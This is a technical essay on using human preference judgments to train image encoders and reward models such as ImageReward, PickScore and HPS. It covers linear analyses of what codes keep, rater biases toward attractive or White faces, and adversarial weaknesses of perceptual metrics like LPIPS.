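Training moves the preferred image's code along $u$ and the other image's code the opposite way. Each update is scaled by $1-P$, which is 0.12 if the preferred image's score is already 2 higher and 0.88 if it is 2 lower, so choices the model gave a low probability produce larger updates. If the encoder is also linear, with $z=Vx$, the gradient for its weights is $-(1-P)\,u\,(x_w-x_l)^\top$, so whatever the two images have in common cancels out.

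Engineers can apply this loss in three ways. The cheapest is to freeze the encoder and train only a small network, the head, that computes the score from the code. If people judge the face and the code holds only the background, the head can do no better than guessing, and the loss stays at $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Fine-tuning some or all of the encoder lets it start extracting the face, but nothing in the preference loss protects the background. A joint objective keeps the decoder and adds the two losses together:

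$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}.$$

### The joint objective in the linear case

Balestriero and LeCun solved a linear version of this problem exactly. Put the images in the columns of a matrix $X$ and the targets to predict in the columns of $Y$. The encoder $V$ produces a code of $K$ numbers, from which $Z$ reconstructs the image and $W$ predicts the targets:

$$\min_{V,W,Z}\ \|Z^\top V^\top X-X\|^2+\mu\,\|W^\top V^\top X-Y\|^2.$$

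(They put their weight $\lambda$ on the reconstruction term, so $\mu=1/\lambda$.) For any given encoder, the best $Z$ and $W$ are ordinary least-squares fits. Substituting them leaves a problem in $V$ alone. By the theorem, the best code follows the $K$ leading eigenvectors of

$$X^\top X+\mu\,Y^\top Y,$$

among the patterns that a linear encoder can produce. Each entry of this matrix compares two images, first by their pixels and then by their targets. With $\mu=0$ the solution is PCA, and as $\mu$ grows without limit it approaches a linear regression on the targets. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the linear analysis carries over to a high-capacity nonlinear encoder if the decoder is linear. With a nonlinear decoder, it holds only at the start of training.

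The theorem needs a numerical target, so suppose each image has a utility equal to its face feature, and we replace the comparisons with squared error on that utility. In the two-feature example, the background has an eigenvalue of 9 and the face has $1+\mu$. A code of one number switches from the background to the face once $\mu$ exceeds 8, the same threshold as for matching the code to a pretrained encoder that contains only the face. As in the original example, no mixture of the two features beats the better pure code.

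Real comparisons would need a larger weight $\mu$. A code that holds the face instead of the background still adds 8 to the reconstruction error, but it can lower the Bradley-Terry loss by at most 0.69 per comparison, even if people always choose by the face. So $\mu$ would have to exceed 11.5 for the face code to have the lower total loss. If people follow the face only 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss can't fall below 0.56, so the reduction is at most 0.13 and $\mu$ would have to exceed 61. Inconsistent raters considerably reduce the effect of the preference loss on the encoder, even when they judge the right feature.

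### One score, few directions

When images have two small features, training on a single score can lose the difference between them. Suppose images vary in the background, a face and a hand, with independent variances of 9, 1 and 1. The utility is the sum of the face and hand features, and the code has room for two numbers. For every positive $\mu$, the best code stores the background and the sum of face and hand, but not the difference between face and hand, so swapping an image's face and hand values leaves its code unchanged.

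With one utility per image, $Y$ has one row and $Y^\top Y$ has rank one, so even a very large $\mu$ forces only the utility into the code. Squared pixel error determines what fills the remaining space. If people rated faces and hands separately, $Y$ would have two rows, and the code would hold both features once $\mu$ exceeded 8.

Actual reward models are less restricted than this. A nonlinear head can respond to different features in different images. In models based on CLIP, the direction $u$ is the code of the prompt, so a prompt about a portrait can change the image encoder differently from a prompt about a street sign. But for any one picture and prompt, the loss still depends on the encoder's output only through one number.

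The labels often contain more detail than the loss uses. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators rated each generated image for its match to the prompt and its fidelity, ticked boxes for specific faults, and then ranked all the images for that prompt. The training loss uses only the rankings. The unused labels record some of the faults that people notice most, such as distorted or missing body parts, which the annotators marked in an average of 21% of images.

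Overfitting is also likely when there are few labels. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so the 136,892 comparisons in ImageReward's dataset hold at most about 17 kilobytes, while the encoder has hundreds of millions of adjustable weights. The true figure is lower because the comparisons overlap. Ranking six images gives 15 comparisons, but these carry at most 9.5 bits because only 720 rankings are possible. If the preferred images in a small dataset happen to have warmer colours, the encoder can lower the loss by responding to warmth, even if the raters were judging something else.

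### How reward models train their encoders

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. It combines the image and text features, and a head turns the result into a score. Xu and colleagues found that the model converged quickly and then overfitted, so they froze part of BLIP. Of the proportions they tried, freezing 70% of the transformer layers gave the best accuracy. They don't give the accuracies at the other settings in their main results, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

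ImageReward's test of dataset size suggests that a reward model learns much of what it can from fairly few labels. BLIP's own matching score agreed with people on 57.8% of test comparisons. Training on 1,000 prompts raised this to 63.1%, and training on 8,000 raised it to 65.1%. The gains may shrink partly because people often disagree with each other. In a separate check, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and ImageReward agreed with the annotators equally often.

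Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, took their comparisons from people who were using a web app to generate pictures for themselves. They used 583,747 of these to fine-tune CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP. The resulting score, PickScore, is

$$s(\text{prompt},x)=T\;E_{\text{text}}(\text{prompt})\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x),$$

where $T$ is a learned scale. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, extended so that a tie counts as half a vote for each image. Prompts with many comparisons get less weight per comparison, to keep the model from fitting a few popular prompts. Training lasted 4,000 steps with 128 comparisons each, which is less than one pass through the data, and Kirstain and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation data.

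PickScore agreed with users on 70.5% of test comparisons, against 60.8% for CLIP-H before fine-tuning. Human judges shown the same pairs agreed with the users only 68.0% of the time, and Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman. But the test set has only 500 comparisons, so the 2.5-point gap is not much larger than the sampling error of about two points. The judges also didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

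Kirstain and colleagues tried a variant that also trained the model to tell the preferred image from the images for other prompts, as in CLIP's original training. They expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell to 65.2%. They report no test of whether the general abilities survived. They did notice that PickScore often chose a more attractive picture than CLIP-H did, sometimes one that matched the prompt less well.

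The Human Preference Score (HPS) series also began by fine-tuning CLIP on comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which combines an image encoder with a language model, and trained all its parameters on 1.5 million comparisons. Its loss treats each score as a distribution with its own mean and spread, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions. If one image's mean score is 2 higher, the usual probability that people prefer it is 88%. If each score also has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 73%. If an annotator then picks the other image, that answer adds about 1.3 to the loss instead of 2.1, so a mistaken answer changes the encoder less.

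The choice of network affected accuracy far more than the choice of loss. On the paper's own test set, accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy only to 76.3%, although the difference was 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic. Changing the network changes the language model as well as the image encoder, so these results don't show how much a better image encoder contributes.

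*HPSv3++* (2026) extends the series with comparisons of pictures from a newer generator, Qwen-Image. Annotators compared the pictures once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included clear faces and plausible anatomy. This is a step toward separate ratings, but both kinds of comparison train a single score.

The table gives each model's accuracy on three test sets. Random guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, because the scoring gives half credit for ties.

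| Model | Training on preferences | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | none | 57.1% | 60.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | BLIP, 70% of transformer layers frozen | 65.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP-H, fine-tuned | 61.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned | 65.7% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B, all parameters | 66.8% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
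| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B, all parameters, then image encoder frozen | 66.0% | 70.5% | 86.7% |

CLIP's scores in the first row are poor, and *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) likewise finds that the matching scores of CLIP and BLIP do about as well as random selection. Measuring how well a picture fits a caption is evidently little help in choosing the better of two pictures that both fit.

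Preference training also transfers unevenly. Training on its own comparisons helped ImageReward little on Pick-a-Pic, where it beats untuned CLIP-H by only 0.3 points. PickScore gains 9.7 points there but only 4.5 on ImageReward's test. The two datasets used different raters and instructions, and the scores may reflect the raters' tastes and biases as well as their judgments of quality.

### Frozen or tuned?

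None of the comparisons so far changes only whether the image encoder is frozen. HPSv3++ comes closer, because its training has two stages. In the first, the whole model learns from the new comparisons, with a safeguard against forgetting the old ones. At each step, training computes one gradient $p$ from new data and one gradient $q$ from old data. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the part of $p$ that points against $q$:

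$$p'=p-\frac{p^\top q}{q^\top q}\,q.$$

For example, if $q=(1,0)$ and $p=(-1,2)$, the update $p'$ is $(0,2)$. This stage raised accuracy on the new comparisons from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetics and from 67.4% to 79.8% for prompt-following. Accuracy on the older HPSv3 test fell by only 1.1 points. The safeguard resembles the penalty in gLocal, which kept an encoder's original neighbours while fitting similarity judgments. But the safeguard here protects only what the model had learned about older preferences, not other abilities such as reading small text.

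The second stage freezes the image encoder and the language model. It trains the head and two other networks: a small one that connects the encoder to the language model, and an extra one that estimates from image features how capable the generator was. Accuracy rose by another 4.4 points on aesthetics, 8.3 on prompt-following and 10.2 on the HPSv3 test. So a reward model can improve a lot with a frozen image encoder, presumably because the encoder's features already contained the necessary information.

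The stages differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of freezing and tuning. The second stage also used unlabeled pictures from several generators and gave the model information about how far the generator's training had progressed. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers trained the extra network. When they pretrained it and then froze it, accuracy on the HPSv3 test was 77.8%, compared with 81.8% when the pretrained network could keep learning and 86.7% when the network started from random weights.

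Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison on a related task in *Investigate the Low-Level Visual Perception in Vision-Language Based Image Quality Assessment*. They trained a vision-language model, mPLUG-Owl2, to label a picture as clean or name its distortion from seven kinds, including blur, noise and compression. The model has an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Li and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of the model on the same 14,306 images.

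| Parts fine-tuned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| Projector | 72.1% |
| Language model | 74.2% |
| Projector and language model | 74.2% |
| Image encoder | 83.4% |
| Image encoder and projector | 88.8% |
| Image encoder and part of the language model | 91.5% |

With the image encoder frozen, accuracy never exceeded 74.2%, even when everything after it was tuned. Tuning only the encoder gave 83.4%. The original encoder therefore seems to have lost some of the evidence of distortion, or to have stored it in a form that the later parts couldn't use. Tuning the encoder also brought the image features closer to the word for the distortion, increasing cosine similarity by 181%, compared with 87% when only the projector was tuned.

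These labels name a fault, so they give the encoder more specific information than a choice between two pictures would. The test may also be too easy, because Li and colleagues split the images at random. If versions of the same photograph fell on both sides, the model could have recognised the photograph.

The same study gives some support to the point about single scores. Q-Instruct, a version of the same model that other researchers tuned to judge image quality, correctly named only 9.1% of the distortions. Li and colleagues note that such models can predict quality scores well and still fail at basic perception. But Q-Instruct mostly answered "blur" or "jitter", so the low figure may partly reflect a bias toward those answers and not only what its encoder misses.

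### Preferences and similarity in robot learning

Robotics researchers have used both kinds of question to decide what an encoder should keep. A robot that learns from camera images can easily learn a coincidence. For example, if people preferred the runs in which it carried a cup upright, and those runs happened to be on a blue table, a reward trained on their choices may favour blue tables.

Bobu and colleagues, in the 2023 paper *SIRL*, therefore learned the features separately, before learning the reward. They asked people which robot behaviours were similar and trained the representation on the answers. In simulations and a user study, this representation generalised better than one trained without human input or one trained directly on the task, although the paper describes it as far from perfect. In the linear example, a similarity answer can depend on both the face and the hand, while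 a preference depends only on their combined value.

Tian and colleagues, in *What Matters to You?*, also from 2023, used preferences to fine-tune the visual encoder itself. They then rewarded the robot when the encoded video of its behaviour resembled encoded videos of behaviour people had preferred. Because the reward compares whole sequences of codes, it can use more of the code than a single weighted sum does. The encoder also worked for a robot with a different body from the one in its training videos. The two studies show that human answers can make a code more useful for a task, but they don't show that the code keeps the details whose absence a viewer would notice, because neither study reconstructs images for people to look at.

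### Preferences and tokenizers

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train an autoencoder or tokenizer on preference comparisons. Researchers more often use these comparisons to train the generator that works with the tokenizer's codes. *VARGPT-v1.1* (2025), a model that both interprets and generates images, uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred output more likely without training a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues had earlier used ImageReward's gradient to train a diffusion model. A diffusion model generates an image from noise without using the tokenizer's encoder, so the gradient never reaches the encoder.

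To train the encoder on people's preferences, an engineer could pass an image through the whole autoencoder, have a reward model score the copy, and send the gradient back through the decoder to the encoder. But a score that depends only on the copy has the same weakness as an ordinary adversarial loss, because it doesn't reward the encoder for preserving the identity of a person in the image. A copy with the wrong face may even score higher than one with the right face if the wrong face is more attractive. Training directly against the score would also reward the autoencoder for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

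The rater therefore has to see the original. *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) collected comparisons of this kind, with 900 answers for each pair of tokenizers. Workers saw an image with two reconstructions and chose the better one for faithfulness and visual quality, or declared a tie. The paper used these answers to evaluate finished tokenizers, but they could also serve as training data.

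When raters can see the original, the natural score for a copy is the negative of a weighted error, $-(m_be_b^2+m_fe_f^2)$, where $e_b$ and $e_f$ are the errors in the background and the face. The Bradley-Terry loss can estimate the ratio $m_f/m_b$ from people's choices. If raters are indifferent between an error of 3 in the background and an error of 1 in the face, the ratio is 9, which is the ratio at which the one-number code switches to the face. The judgments behind LPIPS had the same form, but they covered only small patches, so they can't be used to estimate this ratio. A few hundred answers might be enough to estimate one ratio, but training a network to predict the ratios for every kind of picture would take far more.

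## Do encoders trained on human judgments take over the raters' biases?

Weights estimated from people's choices can be wrong if something other than the quality being judged also influences those choices. A rater asked to pick the better-drawn portrait may pick the better-looking person, and the recorded answer doesn't include the reason. Researchers have found biases of this kind in raters, datasets, reward models' scores and the images that generators produce to raise those scores. They have rarely tested the encoder itself, whose code may be unbiased even when the score is biased.

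### Quality and bias in one number

We can extend the two-feature example with a bias feature $a$, such as the person's attractiveness. It has a variance of 1, is independent of the background and the face, and should not count toward quality. In this example, raters nevertheless score each image by $f+a$, and training uses the earlier joint objective, with weight $\mu$ on the squared error in predicting the score.

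A one-number code that holds the background loses both other features, for a reconstruction error of 2. It also can't predict the score, which has a variance of 2. A code that holds $f+a$ predicts the score exactly, but it loses the background (an error of 9) and the difference between $f$ and $a$ (an error of 1). The total losses are

$$2+2\mu\ \text{ for the background},\qquad 10\ \text{ for the sum},$$

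so the best code switches to the sum once $\mu$ exceeds 4. With unbiased raters, $\mu$ had to exceed 8. The bias makes the score vary more, so a code that can't predict it has a higher loss.

As with the face and the hand in the earlier example, the code doesn't separate the two features. An image with a face feature of 2 and a bias feature of 0 is reconstructed with 1 for each, so the face feature is weaker and the person looks more attractive than in the original.

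A smaller bias has a smaller effect. If raters score by $f+\beta a$, the threshold is $8/(1+\beta^2)$. At $\beta=0.5$ the threshold is 6.4, and the code holds 80% of the variance in the face feature and 20% in the bias feature. A longer code can avoid mixing the two. A code of three numbers holds all three features, so a probe can read the face feature without the bias, even if the score still adds them.

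### Raters and attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether attractiveness sways judgments of image quality. Each of 47 participants ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", then rated every face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes can't explain the ranking.

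Participants tended to give the higher rank to the real face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The difference in attractiveness was larger when they were asked about aesthetics (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity seems to reduce the bias without removing it. Participants who spent longer on the survey showed less bias, though not significantly.

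One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high rank may have raised a face's rating. Mannering and colleagues also had to assume that the real photographs were about equally good.

They then used the answers to simulate a leaderboard where image generators gain or lose points (Elo ratings) depending on which picture people prefer. From each set they took a less attractive real face and a more attractive generated one, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning two thirds of comparisons. When they instead took more attractive real faces (63.5) and less attractive generated ones (53.7), the real faces led by only about 12 points. Because the researchers constructed these pairings, the simulation shows that a leaderboard could be distorted but doesn't establish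 that any existing one is.

### From comparisons to scores

The datasets used to train reward models show a less consistent pattern, at least for gender. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, examined pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, doing the same activity, such as cooking or reading. People favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, but the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. As a rough check, a fair coin would give at least 18 heads in 26 flips about 4% of the time and at least 11 in 18 about 24% of the time, so the Pick-a-Pic result could easily be chance.

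The evidence on attractiveness is stronger once comparisons have become scores. Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity portraits and used a generative model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 labeled attributes, which gave 16,000 edited pictures. For each attribute, they correlated the strength of the edit with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation in four of five reward models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another model trained on preferences. (In MPS, a pointy nose did equally well to two decimal places.)

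An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its apparent age or leave fewer artifacts, so the researchers also tested real photographs. They used HPSv3, the only one of the five models trained on any real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 on each of two datasets, a weaker link than with the edited faces, but one that editing can't explain.

ImageReward is the exception. Its correlation with attractiveness was 0.30, which ranked fourth among the attributes, and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. Mannering and colleagues suggest this may be because the annotators' instructions stressed fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt over personal taste. Rating each picture before ranking it may also have focused the annotators on quality. But ImageReward also started from a different pretrained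 network and kept most of its layers frozen, so the instructions are only one possible explanation.

A model with little bias toward attractive faces can still have other biases. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, scored sets of matched images of people who differ mainly in race or gender. ImageReward and HPS ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest", so the ranking doesn't simply reflect a link between White faces and praise. When the prompt named an occupation, several models gave higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs.

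The matched images aren't perfect counterfactuals, because they sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, shows how much such differences can matter. Xu changed only the lightness of the skin, in small steps in both directions, and compared the scores with those of the unaltered picture. On faces from an image generator, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores pictures without a prompt, clearly favoured darker skin. On 210 real faces, it favoured lighter skin, and the preference was 6.5 times smaller.

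On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore mostly gave lower scores when the skin was altered, whether it was made lighter or darker. The same change in lightness outside the skin lowered their scores by a similar amount, so the drop seems to come from the alteration rather than the skin tone. HPSv2 hardly responded to skin lightness, and ImageReward's response was too weak to establish a pattern.

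Xu's results neither confirm nor refute the racial rankings, because hair and face shape also affect how people perceive race. Abdel Magid and colleagues had rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race partly for this reason. But Xu's results do weaken any conclusion that rests on generated pictures alone. Cai and colleagues scored pictures from the generator FLUX and found that HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both gave White people slightly less than an equal share of preference, which conflicts with the ranking from the matched images. The direction of a measured racial bias evidently depends on the test images as well as on the model.

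### Faces after optimisation

Small differences in score can add up when a program searches for pictures that score well. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, a method that leaves the image generator fixed and adjusts the random noise it starts from to raise the score. They began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt said only "doctor". Raising the score should have improved the picture without changing who was in it.

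Under HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black people ended up classified as White. Of all the images that began as non-White, 89.2% changed to White under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. Images that began as White nearly always stayed White.

Disturbing the noise isn't enough to explain the shift. If the generator tends to draw White people anyway, any change to carefully chosen noise might turn non-White faces White. But when the researchers ran the search in reverse, lowering the score, non-White faces mostly stayed non-White. The classifier is still a weakness, because its errors could depend on the same features that the search changed. It assigned race by comparing each picture's CLIP code with the average codes of photographs of people who had reported their own race.

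Mannering and colleagues used the same method with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For one generator, PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt, but here raising it made the match worse. In a separate run of 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

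### Inherited or added?

Many reward models start from CLIP, so some of these biases may predate preference training. Cai and colleagues compared CLIP with three models fine-tuned from it. They generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and scored them against prompts that used "person" in place of "man" or "woman". They then subtracted the women's average score from the men's and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They also tuned a video generator on each fine-tuned model's scores. Before tuning, about 90% of the people in its videos were men.

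| Reward model | Score gap, men minus women | Men in videos after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| CLIP, trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| CLIP, trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

Preference training clearly added bias to HPSv2.0. It turned CLIP's slight preference for women into a large gap in favour of men, which matches the pattern in HPDv2. The gaps for HPSv2.1 and PickScore hardly differ from CLIP's, and only HPSv2.0's average shift was statistically significant.

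The last two rows come from a direct test. Cai and colleagues took 2.94 million pairs that each showed a man and a woman doing the same thing. They labeled the man as preferred in one copy of the dataset and the woman in the other, then trained a reward model from CLIP on each copy. Only the preferred gender differed between the copies, so it must have caused the difference between the two models. The experiment shows that biased labels can produce a biased score, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is, because real raters would never be so consistent.

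The cause of the video results is harder to identify. HPSv2.1, with a score gap of −0.10, reduced the share of men further than the model trained to prefer women, whose gap was −0.74, so something other than the average gap must have contributed. The shift under HPSv2.1 and PickScore may also come partly from CLIP, since Cai and colleagues didn't tune a video generator on CLIP's own scores. ReNO includes that comparison for race. CLIP alone turned 36.2% of non-White faces White, while HPS, which builds on CLIP, turned 89.2%. This suggests that HPS inherited some bias from CLIP and added more, though the two scores may not have influenced the images with equal strength.

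The attractiveness bias looks more like something preference training added. CLIP's strongest correlations in the editing test were with heavy makeup (−0.33) and bushy eyebrows (0.33), and attractiveness wasn't among its top five attributes. Mannering and colleagues conclude that the pattern emerges only with preference training. They cite the LAION-Aesthetics predictor as another control without human preferences, but this is questionable because people rated the predictor's training images, although they scored them one at a time instead of comparing them.

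A defender of human judgments could reply that the alternatives aren't neutral either. The CLIP results support this for pretrained encoders, and a simple calculation supports it for pixel losses. Suppose one feature varies only among a tenth of the people in a dataset, with a variance of 4, and another varies only among the rest, with a variance of 1. Averaged over the dataset, their variances are 0.4 and 0.9, so an encoder that can keep only one number keeps the majority's feature, even though the minority's feature varies more within its group.

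The squared error from a missing detail also depends on brightness. If a wrinkle changes pixel values by 10%, that is 20 levels on a surface at 200 and 8 levels on one at 80. Leaving the wrinkle out of the copy therefore produces 6.25 times as much squared error on the lighter surface. This suggests that pixel training could lose more detail in darker skin, but none of the audits tested tokenizers for this.

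So an engineer can't avoid bias by avoiding raters, but that doesn't excuse the bias that raters add. HPSv2.0's large gap appeared during preference training, regardless of CLIP's faults.

### Is the bias in the encoder?

A score can be biased even when the ratings were never used to train the encoder. LAION-Aesthetics is a small predictor on top of CLIP's code, so any bias in its score comes from CLIP or from how the predictor uses the code. Much of the bias in PickScore or HPSv2.0 could have the same sources. Their training did change the encoder, but none of these audits compared the codes from before and after training.

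The closest evidence on encoders comes from similarity judgments about faces. *A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) trained an encoder on 638,180 odd-one-out judgments from 1,645 people, without any labels for what the faces showed. Of the encoder's 128 code numbers, 22 remained in use. People who examined the highest-scoring faces for each of these 22 described them with words such as "male", "black", "east asian" and "elderly".

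This alone doesn't show bias, since faces do differ in these ways and a useful face encoder might need to store those differences. Smiles are stronger evidence, because the instructions told people to ignore facial expression, but one code number still came to represent smiling and another a neutral expression. The encoder had learned a feature that people used despite being asked not to.

To find out whether preference training does the same, researchers could compare frozen codes from the same encoder before and after training on preferences. They would need photographs in which a visible flaw, such as a misshapen eye, varies independently of the person's attractiveness. They would train a separate probe on each set of codes to predict the flaw's severity, then vary only the attractiveness and measure how much each probe's prediction changes.

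In the toy example with a one-number code, the best linear probe for the face is $(f+a)/2$, so raising $a$ by 1 moves the prediction by 0.5 although the face hasn't changed. With a three-number code the prediction doesn't move, and any bias in the score must come from the part of the model that computes the score. Testing whether a probe can predict attractiveness would not show whether the encoder took over the raters' bias, because the encoder may have stored attractiveness before it was trained on their preferences. A control encoder, trained on the same pairs with randomly assigned preferences, would show whether extra training alone causes a change.

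The answer affects which remedies can work. Mannering and colleagues corrected the scores after training. They replaced each score $S$ with

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1,$$

where $A$ is the attractiveness that a separate network predicts. They chose the two constants to keep $\hat S$ close to $S$ while making it carry as little information about $A$ as possible. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. In all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the correlation after correction was 0.11 or lower.

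The correction needs only 1,000 pictures for each combination, but it doesn't change the encoder. A tokenizer whose code had merged face and attractiveness would still return the wrong face. The correction also depends on the attractiveness network, which learned from other people's ratings and matched their labels only 81% of the time. Changing the instructions to raters acts before the bias enters the data, and Mannering and colleagues consider it the more durable finding. But they didn't train a reward model on judgments collected with the fidelity wording, so its benefit for a score or a code is still a guess.

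### Whose judgment?

A single score for each picture averages the ratings of whoever happened to rate it. Xu cites an audit by Taylor and colleagues of how the LAION-Aesthetics predictor was built. Its training images were mostly photographs, and the raters were largely English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the score could be better described as a measure of photorealism.

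The face-similarity study suggests that the choice of raters matters. Andrews and colleagues learned weights for each person, between 0 and 1, that represent how much each number in the code counts in that person's judgments. When they randomly reassigned the answers among people, accuracy on new faces fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. A classifier using only the weights could also predict which of two nationalities or regions of ancestry a person belonged to, with a score of 86% to 88%, where 50% is chance. The raters' backgrounds evidently affected which differences between faces they noticed.

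Collecting more answers from the same kind of people doesn't correct this. If rater $r$ scores images by $f+\beta_r a$, the average score is $f+\bar\beta a$. Averaging cancels opposite biases but doesn't reduce a bias that every rater shares.

Keeping only unanimous answers, as the NIGHTS dataset does, can make a shared bias more prominent in the data. Suppose a shared bias leads each rater to the same answer 90% of the time on some questions, while on others tastes differ and raters split 60 to 40. Six independent raters would all agree on about 53% of the first kind and 5% of the second, so questions affected by the shared bias would make up a larger share of the filtered dataset.

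Recent work tries to preserve the differences between people. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used judgments from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. They kept DreamSim, the similarity measure trained on NIGHTS, frozen and learned a personal weight for each of the 1,792 numbers it uses to encode an image. On photographs not used to learn the weights, the average correlation with a person's own judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314, with an increase for all eight people.

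They then used both versions to fine-tune models that predict a person's brain activity from an image. Fine-tuning on the general DreamSim brought these models closer to each person's judgments, but didn't capture which people judged alike. Fine-tuning on the personal versions did both. Eight people are too few to show how perception varies in a population, and these models don't reconstruct images.

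Personal weights suit an encoder because many people can share one code. But they only work if the code keeps apart the features that people weigh differently. If training on an average score has reduced face and attractiveness to their sum, a personal weight can scale that sum but can't separate the two.

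## Are encoders shaped by human judgments easier to exploit?

ReNO's search could raise a score by changing who was in the picture because the score didn't match what people meant to judge. Any program that searches for high scores can exploit such a mismatch. An attacker can greatly change an image's code by altering the image too slightly for anyone to see. A generator trained to raise a score can also produce pictures that look worse to everyone as their scores improve. An encoder that resists invisible changes may still give ugly pictures high scores, so the two failures need separate tests.

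### Why human labels might make it worse

Encoders shaped by human judgments are easier to exploit, the argument goes, because human labels make them sensitive to the few features that raters responded to but hardly constrain their response to anything else. An optimiser would then find patterns that change the encoder's output without changing anyone's opinion.

The earlier example with a background and a face can include such a pattern. Let $e_n$ be the size of a faint pattern that people can't see, and let the encoder's distance be

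$$m_be_b^2+m_fe_f^2+m_ne_n^2.$$

If the pattern never varies in the images people compare, their answers don't depend on it, so training on those answers doesn't push $m_n$ down. An attacker can then raise the distance by adding the pattern.

But $m_n$ was present before anyone collected human judgments. Fine-tuning that raises $m_f$ from 1 to 9 and leaves $m_n$ unchanged makes the pattern less important relative to the face. Human labels add to the danger only if training also raises $m_n$, which could happen if the same weights in the network respond to both the face and the pattern.

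### LPIPS under small changes

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested distances on 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all raters agreed. They altered the version that the distance rated closer to the original, changing no colour value by more than about 4 out of 255, and counted how often the answer flipped. The last column below is calculated from their counts, assuming an attacker would leave alone the triplets that the distance already got wrong.

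| Distance | Agreement with raters | Correct answers that flipped | Agreement after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 79.7% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72% |

LPIPS agrees with people much better than pixel error does, but not when someone has tampered with the image. DISTS, another distance that uses a network's features, keeps most of its agreement with people on tampered images. This may be because it smooths the features and compares overall statistics instead of single positions. So a distance can match people well without being as vulnerable to tampering as LPIPS.

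Human judgments set only LPIPS's channel weights, so the table doesn't show that they caused its weakness. PIM, a distance trained on video frames without human judgments, offers a partial check. Ghildyal and Liu made image changes that fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested other distances on them. The changes flipped 33% and 35% of the correct answers from the two versions of PIM, compared with 28% for LPIPS with VGG and 9% for pixel error. Training without human judgments evidently didn't protect PIM.

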